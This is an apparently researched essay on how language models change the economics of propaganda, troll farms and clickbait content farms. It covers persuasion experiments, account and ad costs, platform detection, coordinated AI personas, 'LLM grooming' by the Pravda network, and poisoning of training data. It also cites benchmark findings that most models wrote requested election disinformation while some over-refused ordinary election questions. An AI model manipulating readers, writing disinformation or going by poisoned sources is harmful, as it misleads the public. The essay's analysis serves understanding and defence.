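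The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about something neutral. In the first experiment, participants also gave 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to give it their charity earnings instead of another cause. Neither experiment had a human comparison group. The researchers reviewed earlier petition experiments and judged their own effects comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier results varied widely.

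The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The two effects were not significantly correlated across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, or across eight strategies in the second, though with so few cases a moderate correlation could have been missed. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined all the strategies, including asking for small commitments and helping people to plan.

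The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An operation that wants a crowd in the street would therefore do best to talk to sympathisers, and opinion experiments are a poor guide to how many people will turn up.

The charity experiment in the June 2026 study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen human canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Both tried to persuade participants to donate a £1 bonus that they could otherwise keep. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. But giving up a few pence of an unexpected bonus is a very small sacrifice, and signing a petition is not much larger, so neither experiment shows that a chatbot could persuade someone to attend a demonstration.

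### What a conversation costs

The median policy conversation in the June 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. In that time, a troll paid $4 an hour, as in the earlier example, would earn 93 cents, a survey worker paid £12 an hour would earn £2.80, and a canvasser paid £140 an hour would earn nearly £33. The working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a payment of $3.15 for a median of 16 minutes in the debates with GPT-4.

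The cost of using a model depends on how much it writes. Six replies of 294 words total roughly 1,800 words, or about 2,350 tokens. The software also resends the instructions and the earlier conversation with every reply, which adds perhaps 10,000 tokens in total. At Mistral AI's price of 20 cents per million tokens for Ministral 14B, the whole conversation costs about a quarter of a cent. With GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, the replies alone cost about 9 cents.

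In the earlier example with invented figures, a human-written post cost 40 cents in wages and had 100 readers, which is 0.4 cents per reader. A small model can now hold a private conversation for less than that.

Talking to 100,000 people would take trolls about 23,000 hours, or 130 employees working for a month on Burkhard's schedule. Their wages would be $93,000, while using Ministral 14B would cost about $240. A state could have afforded the wages, since the IRA's American project had a budget of over $75,000 for a single month in 2014. But the shortage of staff who could write convincing English was probably a greater obstacle than their pay.

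Nearly all of the saving depends on leaving the model unsupervised. If a person reads a thousand words in five minutes, checking the model's replies takes almost nine minutes and costs 59 cents, only about a third less than having a person hold the conversation. A troll who held two conversations at once would save more than that without a model. None of these figures include the cost of finding people to talk to.

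### How far the results carry over

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a paid study and agreed to a conversation. The researchers' best reply is that participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns with full pay but stayed for seven on average. That shows people will continue a conversation they have started, but not that strangers would start one, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge is a critical bottleneck.

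The effect of conversation depends heavily on how many people take part, as a rough calculation shows. If 1,000 people read a persuasive message and it moves each of them 7 points, the total is 7,000. If 50 of them would talk instead, and conversation moves each of them 10 points, the total is only 500. The operation can also send everyone the message and then talk to the 50 who answer. Those conversations add 3 points each, or 150 in total, about 2% more than the message achieves alone. For conversation alone to have a larger total effect than the message, more than 700 of the 1,000 would have to take part.

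People also respond unevenly, which averages don't show. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants gave their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a good deal early on and then moved partway back.

The human persuaders could only type, which weakens any claim that AI beats canvassers in general. Canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner may count for more, and their audience may already know and trust them. This limitation matters less when comparing AI with trolls, who also type to strangers.

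The researchers switched off copying and pasting so that nobody could bring in machine-written text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A troll, however, could paste from a file of ready-made paragraphs full of facts and match much of the AI's volume with almost no effort. Since volume explains most of the AI's lead, this method might have done better than the champion debaters, but none of the experiments tried it.

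People also dislike the idea of campaign chatbots. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons in February and March 2026. Respondents were asked to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Some read that the campaign would use a person, and others that it would use an AI chatbot. The chatbot got worse ratings on five of six measures, including how acceptable the contact was and what people thought of the organisation behind it. The gap in acceptability was over half a point on a seven-point scale.

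The sixth measure was willingness to take part, and the chatbot made no difference to it. Average willingness was slightly below the middle of the scale in both countries, so people weren't keen to talk to a human campaigner either. Participants were only imagining the encounter, and real refusal rates might differ. The damage to its reputation is a reason for an open campaign to be careful. A covert operation doesn't disclose that it uses a chatbot and has no good reputation to lose, so the dislike would affect it only if people noticed the chatbot.

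People might notice that they are talking to a machine. About three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. Salvi and colleagues found that people who thought they were facing an AI agreed with it more, though they may have guessed that it was an AI because its arguments were good. In the June 2026 experiments, participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. On a real platform, a 294-word reply in under a second would reveal most bots. A troll who slowed the model down to avoid suspicion would lose much of the model's advantage.

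The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

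A campaign could compensate for the decay by talking to people in the last days before a vote, or by talking to them again later. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated political conversations accumulate. The quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since Claude's influence fell as people had more chances to find it unreliable.

### What an anonymous troll could use

An anonymous account in a comment thread can use any technique that doesn't need the reader's cooperation, such as posting a good general message, choosing a persona to suit the audience or filling its replies with facts. Tailoring a message to one person helps little there, because everyone in the thread sees the same reply.

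Every experiment measured the person in the conversation, so the results do not carry over to other people reading the thread either. Someone who scrolls past an argument is reading text that other people wrote to each other, and the results for single texts are a better guide to its effect. In public threads, a model adds the ability to answer every comment at any hour. That could make one side look better informed or more numerous to onlookers, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

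The shifts of 10 points or more, the signatures and the donations all depend on a willing partner who stays in the conversation for several minutes. The petitions and donations also involved real organisations, one of them widely known. A troll would have to invent or impersonate an organisation before asking for signatures or money.

The IRA's human staff already held such conversations when they recruited about 100 American activists. At 93 cents per 14 minutes, even ten hours of chat with each activist would have cost about $4,000, far less than the nearly $80,000 the IRA spent on their activities. A model would have saved the IRA very little on these conversations. It could add harm by holding the same kind of conversation with many thousands of sympathisers, if an operation could find them and get them to answer.

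## Getting the text read: accounts, detection and attention

An operation that wants to talk to thousands of sympathisers has to find them first, and even an ordinary post has no effect until a real person sees it. Many sceptics think finding readers was always the hard part of propaganda, and that cheaper writing therefore changes little.

### The bottleneck argument

Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this case in 2023. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, an essay from a newsletter about AI, likewise describes disinformation as easy to produce but hard to get in front of people. The argument has four steps:

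1. Propagandists could already get text cheaply.
2. People's attention is limited, so extra posts mostly compete with the ones already there.
3. A model writes text but doesn't bring readers. Those still have to come from accounts, followers or advertising.
4. Cheaper text therefore adds little harm.

Most of the text that troll farms posted was cheap to produce, though a few kinds were expensive. The most famous operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), didn't need much text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the IRA published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016 and reached 126 million people on Facebook. Ten times as many items could not have reached ten times as many people, because that would be about four times the population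 of the United States. Many of the extra items would have gone to people who had already seen some.

Limited attention restricts a large operation far more than a small one. Suppose that the posts under a hashtag get a million views a day, shared equally among them, and that other people write 10,000 of those posts. An activist who adds 100 posts gets about 9,900 views, and one who adds 1,000 gets about 90,900, roughly nine times as many. A troll farm that already writes 10,000 posts gets half of all the views, so writing ten times as many would less than double its total, from 500,000 to about 909,000. In practice, platforms favour accounts with followers and posts that other people have liked, so most of the activist's extra posts would probably go unseen.

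Unless the machine also writes more persuasively, the rest of the argument depends on whether a model really brings no readers.

### What accounts and readers cost

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, covers their prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. It cost $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID.

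Accounts on messaging apps cost more, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram. These apps show a user's phone number, so an operation needs numbers from the country it targets. Prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another. The pattern suggests that influence operations buy accounts in this market, although the vendors don't reveal who their customers are.

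A basic account therefore costs less than one hand-written post. If a 10-cent account lasts five weeks and posts ten times a day, it adds about 0.03 cents to the cost of each post. That is a small addition for a troll farm that pays 44 cents for each hand-written post. For a fully automated campaign, however, the account would cost more than twice as much as the text, since Ministral 14B can generate a usable post for about 0.012 cents. These figures leave out the equipment and staff time needed to keep accounts running, which can cost more than the writing.

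An empty account has no readers, and most of the engagement on sale is fake. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested seven platforms in autumn 2025 by buying engagement for harmless posts they had created. At the prices they found, €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X. They also paid €121 for 17,442 fake comments on a set of adverts. These views and comments come from bots, so they help a propagandist only if they lead the platform to show the post to more people or lead people to take it more seriously. The experiment measured how quickly the engagement arrived and how much of it the platforms removed, but not whether it attracted real readers.

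Advertising reaches people more directly. The same researchers bought fake accounts already set up to place adverts and spent €130 on campaigns that received 206,234 views, presumably mostly from real users, at about 0.06 cents per view. One text can serve for all those views, so paying a troll 44 cents to write it would have added only about 0.3% to the cost.

Advertising this cheap also complicates the sceptics' case. In the earlier example, a hand-written post cost 40 cents and had 100 readers. Showing an existing text to another 100 people through these adverts would cost about 6 cents, much less than writing a new post by hand. But glancing at an advert may be worth less than reading a comment, and an advertiser has to get past the platform's checks. X, YouTube, Facebook and TikTok also blocked most or all of the fake comments that the researchers ordered for their own adverts.

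A loyal audience is harder to buy. @TEN_GOP took 21 months to gain nearly 150,000 followers. A model could have written its tweets, but the account would not have grown faster unless those tweets were better than the human-written ones.

### The price of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the full cost of persuasion, from finding a listener to changing that person's mind. They began with two experiments on 10,417 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

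In the first experiment, in December 2024, 5,150 people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a persuasive video or watched an unrelated one. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The persuasive video, chosen because it had worked well in an earlier study, showed a teacher making the same case for three minutes. Support for the policy rose by 15.5 points among people who talked to the chatbot and by 15.7 points among those who watched the teacher. Five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a person.

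Three minutes is long for a political advert, so the second experiment used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. In March 2025, 5,267 people saw an advert, chatted with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and adverts argued for the same tuition policy, for letting transgender people use the toilets that match their gender, or against a $15 minimum wage.

| Increase in agreement | Chatbot | Advert |
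|---|---|---|
| Tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Transgender people's access to toilets | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |

Across all three issues, the chatbot and the adverts were almost equally good at getting people to agree. The adverts did slightly better on a five-point scale that also recorded how strongly people agreed.

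A chatbot only tied with a short advert, whereas later models beat champion debaters. A likely reason is that the chatbot wrote much less. In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues told it to keep each reply under about 60 words, and in both experiments it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation. The models that beat the debaters wrote about that much in a single reply.

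The researchers then estimated what it would cost to persuade people outside a survey. They assumed either method has a lasting effect of 5 points, so that one person in 20 changes their mind. Political practitioners told them that an unskippable YouTube advert had recently cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. Without further adjustment, this comes to $1 per persuaded person.

People pay less attention to an advert at home than in a survey that instructs them to watch carefully. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% because campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. This reduced the advert's estimated effect to 0.05 points and raised its estimated cost to $100 per person persuaded.

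For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Adverts on Meta's platforms reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, or $74 per persuaded person.
- Similar adverts offering a $1 gift card produced 102 conversations. Each cost $2.64, or $53 per persuaded person.
- Recruiting on Prolific would cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded person.

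The computing cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people to talk.

The comparison between $48–74 and $100 is misleading because Chen and colleagues reduced the advert's effect to a hundredth of its survey value but left the chatbot's effect unchanged. They acknowledge this and describe the calculation as a way of setting bounds. Treating the two methods alike gives a very different result:

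| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the advert, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48–74 |
| 100% for both | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | about $7 | about $340–530 |

People who choose to talk to a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's effect might shrink less than the advert's. But even if the chatbot kept its full effect, it would cost about seven to ten times as much as an advert that kept 14% of its effect. The chatbot would be cheaper only if the advert kept less than about 2%.

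The chatbot's figures are also generous because a conversation counts as fully effective if the person made even one remark, whereas survey participants typically took four or five turns. In the gift-card campaign, 59% of the people who opened the chat said nothing.

The same imbalance affects the estimates of how far each method could grow. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing their gift-card advert to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 people, while a month of YouTube adverts seen by 42 million would persuade 21,000. If both methods kept 14% of their effect, the totals would be about 8,000 and 294,000. Chen and colleagues call these people votes, but the experiments measured support for policies, not how anyone voted.

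Finding a willing listener costs far more than running the model, which supports the sceptics on chatbots. But the argument that cheaper text adds little harm has a weakness, because an operation can spend the savings on adverts to reach readers. Musser estimates a saving of roughly $3.2 million on 10 million posts, which would buy 64 million advert views at $50 per thousand. By the method above, those views would persuade about 450,000 people if 14% of the survey effect survived, or 32,000 if only 1% did. A wealthy state could have bought the adverts anyway, so the extra harm would come mainly from operations short of money. Most of these write far fewer than 10 million posts and would save correspondingly less.

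### How platforms catch operations

Matching repeated text is among the simplest ways to find an operation. If hundreds of accounts post the same sentence, software can group them and a moderator can check what else they have in common. This works well against copied text but should work less well when a machine words each post differently.

Platforms can also look at how accounts behave. Accounts in an operation may register together, post in bursts, follow the same pages or mostly talk to one another. These signs don't depend on who wrote the posts, so they remain when a model replaces a troll. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend focusing on this kind of evidence and examining whole conversations instead of single posts.

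In their own test, after five weeks the platforms had removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts that delivered the purchased engagement, up from 13% in 2024. X removed 82%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. Fake engagement sometimes remained after the accounts were deleted, and all the fake engagement on Bluesky was still there after four weeks. User reports helped little, since no platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported.

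Interconnects predicted that language models would mostly hurt platforms with weak or text-based moderation, naming Twitter and Bluesky, and that Meta would probably cope. The removal rates don't follow that pattern. However, these accounts were mostly crude bots boosting cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotions, so they are a poor test of how well platforms catch varied, machine-written propaganda.

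Language models can help moderators too. Dhamani and Engler explained in *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier* (2023) that a traditional filter for content such as incitement to violence may need thousands of labelled examples. A language model can learn the task from a handful, which lets a platform enforce a new rule sooner. It could also help in languages with few labelled examples, although models still work best in English. The net effect on detection depends partly on how quickly each side adopts the technology.

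Operations that use models also leave new kinds of evidence. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads stories largely through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. On 50 of the 84 sites, they found text accidentally left in from the writing process. In 81 articles, this text included a model's claim to be an expert, often with "over 30 years of experience". It included passages in English in 42 articles and comments on the writing task in 115.

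One published article ended with a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked off its instructions. The instructions included rewriting an existing article in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, describing Putin positively, and focusing on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. According to the checklist, the original did not mention them, but the model had added some economic criticism anyway.

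Nearly 10% of the sites' articles also shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the French press. Using a model evidently doesn't guarantee varied text. The operation either missed these mistakes or didn't think them worth fixing, which suggests that nobody was checking the drafts carefully.

Such traces can help identify the model. Models tend to change machine-written text less than human writing when they rewrite it, so Icard and colleagues asked seven models to rewrite the articles. The results support an earlier attribution to Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, and suggest that the operation also used models from Mistral AI. But leaked fragments appeared in only about 9% of the articles, so a moderator who relied on them would miss most of the output.

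### Whether readers notice

Readers are a weak defence against machine-written text. In spring 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people in Britain to tell human writing from the work of 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. The texts imitated the news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies used in an influence operation. Some accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, and others gave a false date for local elections in London. Each participant judged equal numbers of texts by people and by one of the models.

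Texts by nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time. Llama 3 did best at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%, and both passed more often than human-written texts. Posts and replies were the most convincing formats. The models did worst on the London elections, averaging 44%, because local detail mattered there.

The participants knew that some of the texts came from a machine and could compare 15 examples by the same model at each stage. Someone scrolling through a feed has neither advantage, so real detection rates are probably lower. Human trolls' posts also pass as human, so the result matters more for operations whose foreign writers made telltale mistakes. But the experiment did not test whether readers thought locals had written the texts.

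The models' safeguards were not much of an obstacle either. Williams and colleagues also built DisElect, a benchmark of 2,200 requests for election disinformation written without any tricks to get around refusals. Only three of the 13 models refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. Those three refused less often when asked to write as a left-wing person than as a right-wing one, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Models that refused the harmful requests also refused some ordinary questions about elections.

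### Coordinated AI personas

A model might bring in readers if it can put text where people are already looking. Older bot networks mostly posted on their own pages and boosted one another, which produced large numbers but few real readers. Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts, compared its data from 2018–2023 with data from 2024–2025 for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. It found that newer fake accounts were more likely to comment under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians. They also used fewer hashtags, responded to the specific post and interacted less with one another. By commenting under a popular post, an account with no followers can reach some of that post's readers.

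Such accounts can also act together. Software gives each account a persona with its own history and opinions, then has the accounts reply to real users and support one another. A network of 1,140 accounts on X used generative AI to hold automated conversations, according to the University of Cambridge.

Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency already staged arguments among themselves on forums and commented on news articles to reach the articles' readers. A language model can watch thousands of discussions and write a relevant reply within seconds, in several languages. People tend to read the first few comments under a popular post, so replying sooner than a human troll could be a real advantage.

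Nobody has shown how large this advantage is. Cyabra's comparison describes how the accounts behaved but not how many people read them. Comments also compete for limited space, so if several operations automate their replies, each may get a smaller share of the readers.

### Real supporters with machine-written posts

An operation can avoid fake accounts by asking supporters to post from their own. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends an instruction through an app, a model writes a different version for each supporter, and the supporters post the results under their real names. The paper cites investigative reporting that one such platform, LogiVote, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

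When supporters post a campaign's messages, the campaign reaches the readers they already have. If 5,000 people each post a message and 200 friends see each one, the messages are read a million times without the campaign paying for any accounts. The readers know the person who posted, so they may take the message more seriously than one from a stranger.

Most of that reach comes from the supporters, not the model. Act.IL, an app that organised supporters to spread political messages, operated until 2022, and campaigners have long handed out ready-made text. The model saves supporters the trouble of rewriting that text, so more of them may take part, and their friends are less likely to notice that everyone is following the same script. The marginal harm comes from these two changes. A trial could measure it by comparing supporters who receive a template with supporters who receive individual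 versions, but Kunst and colleagues make a conceptual argument and present no such data.

Platforms would also find it harder to justify removing the posts. The accounts are genuine, and Meta's rules on coordinated deception increasingly focus on hostile actors, not citizens campaigning for a cause they believe in. Kunst and colleagues also consider a favourable view, in which the apps let ordinary people pool their influence against wealthier interests. On that view, the deception is in hiding who directs the campaign, since the supporters may sincerely agree with the posts.

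### Publishing for search engines and chatbots

A website with almost no visitors can still influence people if a search engine lists it or a chatbot repeats what it says. The best-known suspected attempt to do this is the Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Later investigations, summarised in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, found that the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Investigators think its main purpose was to get propaganda into the data that language models learn from, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

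Propaganda could reach a chatbot's answers if the chatbot searches the web and finds one of the sites, or if its developer included the articles in the training data. Publishing more articles could make both more likely, since they would cover more possible searches and make up a larger share of the data.

Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a model's medical training text with misinformation made its answers measurably more harmful. If each Pravda article had 500 tokens, a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.012% of a training set of 15 trillion, which is 12 times the share in the experiment. But the experiment was about medicine, and developers can filter out duplicates and known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the whole Pravda network from its training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions.

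The most widely cited test is a 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, who found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, so the figure may no longer apply. The rate also depends on the questions. If auditors ask about claims the network is known to promote, they learn how chatbots handle those claims, but not how often ordinary users come across them.

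When a model repeats a Russian claim, that doesn't prove the Pravda network put it there, because the same stories appear in Russian state media, on social media and in articles debunking them. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four open models about ten disputed claims concerning the war in Ukraine. The models shared the same base model but had further training for different language communities. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most firmly. The study shows that a model's training and the language of the question can change its answers in unexpected ways, though it didn't test the Pravda network's influence.

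There is some evidence that the network's pages have spread beyond its own sites. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, lists a March 2025 report by the Digital Forensic Research Lab on citations of the network in Wikipedia, chatbots and posts on X. Unlike a repeated claim alone, a citation shows that a page was found. A stronger test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with the network's sites available and then blocked, and count how many answers changed.

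How much a machine writer adds here depends on how the network would otherwise fill its pages. At Burkhard's rate of pay, 3.6 million original thousand-word articles would cost at least $43 million, while Ministral 14B could generate that much text for about $1,000. But the network doesn't need original articles, and copying and machine-translating existing reports would also cost very little. A chatbot could repeat a copied article as easily as a new one, so language models would still add harm by giving old propaganda another way to reach readers, even if they had written none of it.

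## Clickbait and commercial content farms

A commercial content farm earns money from its readers, whereas an influence operation spends money to reach readers. The farm's owner needs people to open the articles and see the adverts but doesn't need them to believe what they read, so any change in belief is a by-product. A language model matters to this business mainly because it changes how many pages are profitable to publish.

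### Articles written to order

Demand Media, a Californian company that started in 2006, ran the best-known human content farm. Its software matched the most popular search terms with keywords that advertisers paid to appear beside, as WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina* explains. Freelancers then wrote about the resulting subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011) gives "how to throw a baseball" as an example and puts the number of freelancers at 13,000. In spring 2010 the freelancers produced about 5,700 articles and videos a day, or 2 million a year, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*.

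Reports of what they earned per article vary:

- $5 to $15 in Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010)
- $7 to $10 in the CBS News article
- around $15 in RealClearMarkets' *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011)
- $15 to $20 in Mangalindan's *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (2011)

Some of the variation is probably real, because the company set the fee by how much advertising revenue it expected from the article.

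CBS News divided Demand Media's 2009 content revenue by its 2 million items and got $54 per item. Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reports that the company earned about $10 per thousand page views in early 2009 and $11.81 a year later. The average item therefore had very roughly 5,000 views a year. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010) quotes the prospectus, which put the return on one batch of 2008 articles at 58% a year.

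Demand Media still lost $22 million in 2009, so writers were far from its only expense. At $10 an item, a year's output would have cost about $21 million, less than a tenth of its 2010 revenue of $253 million (which included a business selling web addresses). Software that wrote articles for free would have helped the company, but by less than a drop from $10 an article to nothing suggests.

### Copying in Veles

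Young people in Veles, a poor town in what is now North Macedonia, mostly didn't pay for articles. *Inside the Macedonian Fake-News Complex* (Subramanian, 2017) describes an 18-year-old called Boris (not his real name) who published five to ten articles a day about American politics. His English was too weak to write them, so he copied them from American websites. He posted the links in Facebook groups for Trump supporters, partly through about 200 fake profiles that cost 10 to 50 cents each. Google's automated advertising brought in around $15 per thousand views. Between August and November 2016 he earned nearly $16,000 from two sites, in a country where the average salary was $371 a month.

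At that rate, Boris needed only about a million views. If he kept up his pace until Google suspended the adverts on 24 November, he published roughly 600 to 1,150 articles, each earning $14 to $28 on average. Paying freelancers $15 an article would have taken at least half of his income and possibly all of it. He copied articles instead, which gave him in 2016 most of what a language model offers a farm like his today.

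Others in the town reported similar sums. One told the BBC that he had made about €1,800 in a month, after paying Facebook to show his copied stories to Americans (*The city getting rich from fake news*). Three operators interviewed in 2018 for *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election* put their extra income at around €1,000 a month. Locals also said that six people had each made over $1 million in 2016, but that is hearsay.

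These operators chose political content for business reasons. Mirko Ceselkoski, a marketing teacher whose course many of them took, said that some students had started with health and celebrity pages and found that political ones earned more. Attacks on Hillary Clinton spread further and earned more than attacks on Trump. Ceselkoski recommended a mixture of "80% truth, 20% not truth", because readers could already get true stories from the ordinary press and would realize that a site with only false ones was fake.

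OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* traces the town's political sites to a local lawyer, Trajche Arsov, rather than to apolitical teenagers acting on their own, as the popular story has it. Arsov worked with two Americans and employed American and British writers. Hughes and Waismel-Manor found that Ceselkoski had been teaching since 2011, years before Arsov's sites, and that their interviewees all described profit as the motive. With only nine interviews, they couldn't rule out political backers unknown to the operators. In both accounts, human-run farms could already get fluent English by copying it or hiring people to write it.

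### Sites built to carry adverts

Many farms have no particular subject. The advertising industry calls them made-for-advertising sites. AdExchanger's *Advertisers, Here's One Weird Trick From The ANA* describes their clickbait, filler and slideshows, on pages that sometimes have more adverts than words. They depend on programmatic advertising, in which software places adverts across the web without anyone at the advertiser choosing each site.

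In June 2023 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, published a study of $123 million of this spending by 21 advertisers. ANA found that made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the money and 21% of the adverts shown. The estimated cost to advertisers worldwide was $13 billion a year. ChatGPT was about six months old when the study came out, so people and simple software had probably made most of the sites' pages.

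### What a page has to earn

A page pays for itself if its advertising revenue covers the cost of making it:

**profit = views × revenue per thousand views ÷ 1,000 − cost of the page**

The table shows how many views a page needs to break even at an example rate of $5 per thousand views and at the rates Demand Media and Boris earned. The $5 rate is realistic for 2026, judging by ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), where a thousand adverts on the open market cost $3.58 and sellers kept a little over 70% of what advertisers spent. At those figures, a page with two adverts would earn about $5 per thousand views.

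| Cost of the page | At $5 per thousand | At $11.81 (Demand Media, 2010) | At $15 (Boris, 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 3,000 | 1,270 | 1,000 |
| $7 | 1,400 | 593 | 467 |
| 1 cent | 2 | 1 | 1 |

One cent is a reasonable estimate of the cost of generating an article by machine. At the 2026 prices used earlier, a thousand words cost about 0.03 cents with Ministral 14B, a small open model, and about 5 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra.

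When an article needs only two views to break even, a content farm can profit from subjects that hardly anyone looks up. Suppose that each view earns half a cent, and that a page on the most popular subject gets 3 million views, the second gets half as many, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The thousandth subject gets 3,000 views, which is where a farm paying $15 an article breaks even and should stop. A farm paying one cent an article can go on to subject number 1.5 million, which gets two views.

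| | Paid writers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages worth publishing | 1,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Spending on text | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total views | 22 million | 44 million |
| Advertising revenue | $112,000 | $222,000 |

Pages increase 1,500-fold, but views only double. Total reading would increase even less, because some of the extra 22 million views would come from people who would otherwise have read another page. These figures are invented, and real demand may fall off faster or more slowly, but the general result holds whenever a few subjects attract much of the reading. The number of machine-written pages is therefore a very poor guide to how much people read them.

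A content farm also has to pay for its websites, not just the text. If a new site costs $20 a year for its address and hosting and earns $5 per thousand views, it needs 4,000 views a year to cover that cost, however cheap its pages are to write. The farm can spread the cost over many pages, which gives it another reason to publish in bulk.

A model saves a content farm almost nothing on text compared with copying. But it lets the farm write about subjects nobody has covered and reword what others have written so that the copying is harder to prove. Boris took down one of his sites, an imitation of *The New York Times* with plagiarised articles, as soon as the newspaper sent him a legal demand. A model would not have helped him much with his other work, sharing each link by hand in one Facebook group after another.

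### Counting machine-written pages

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps the best-known count of "AI content farms". In March 2026, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 of them in 16 languages. A site counts only if a model produces a substantial part of its content, it publishes with little human supervision, it looks like the work of journalists, and it doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

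These farms typically publish dozens of articles a day. If each published two dozen, together they would produce about 72,000 a day, more than 12 times as many as Demand Media did when human content farms were at their peak.

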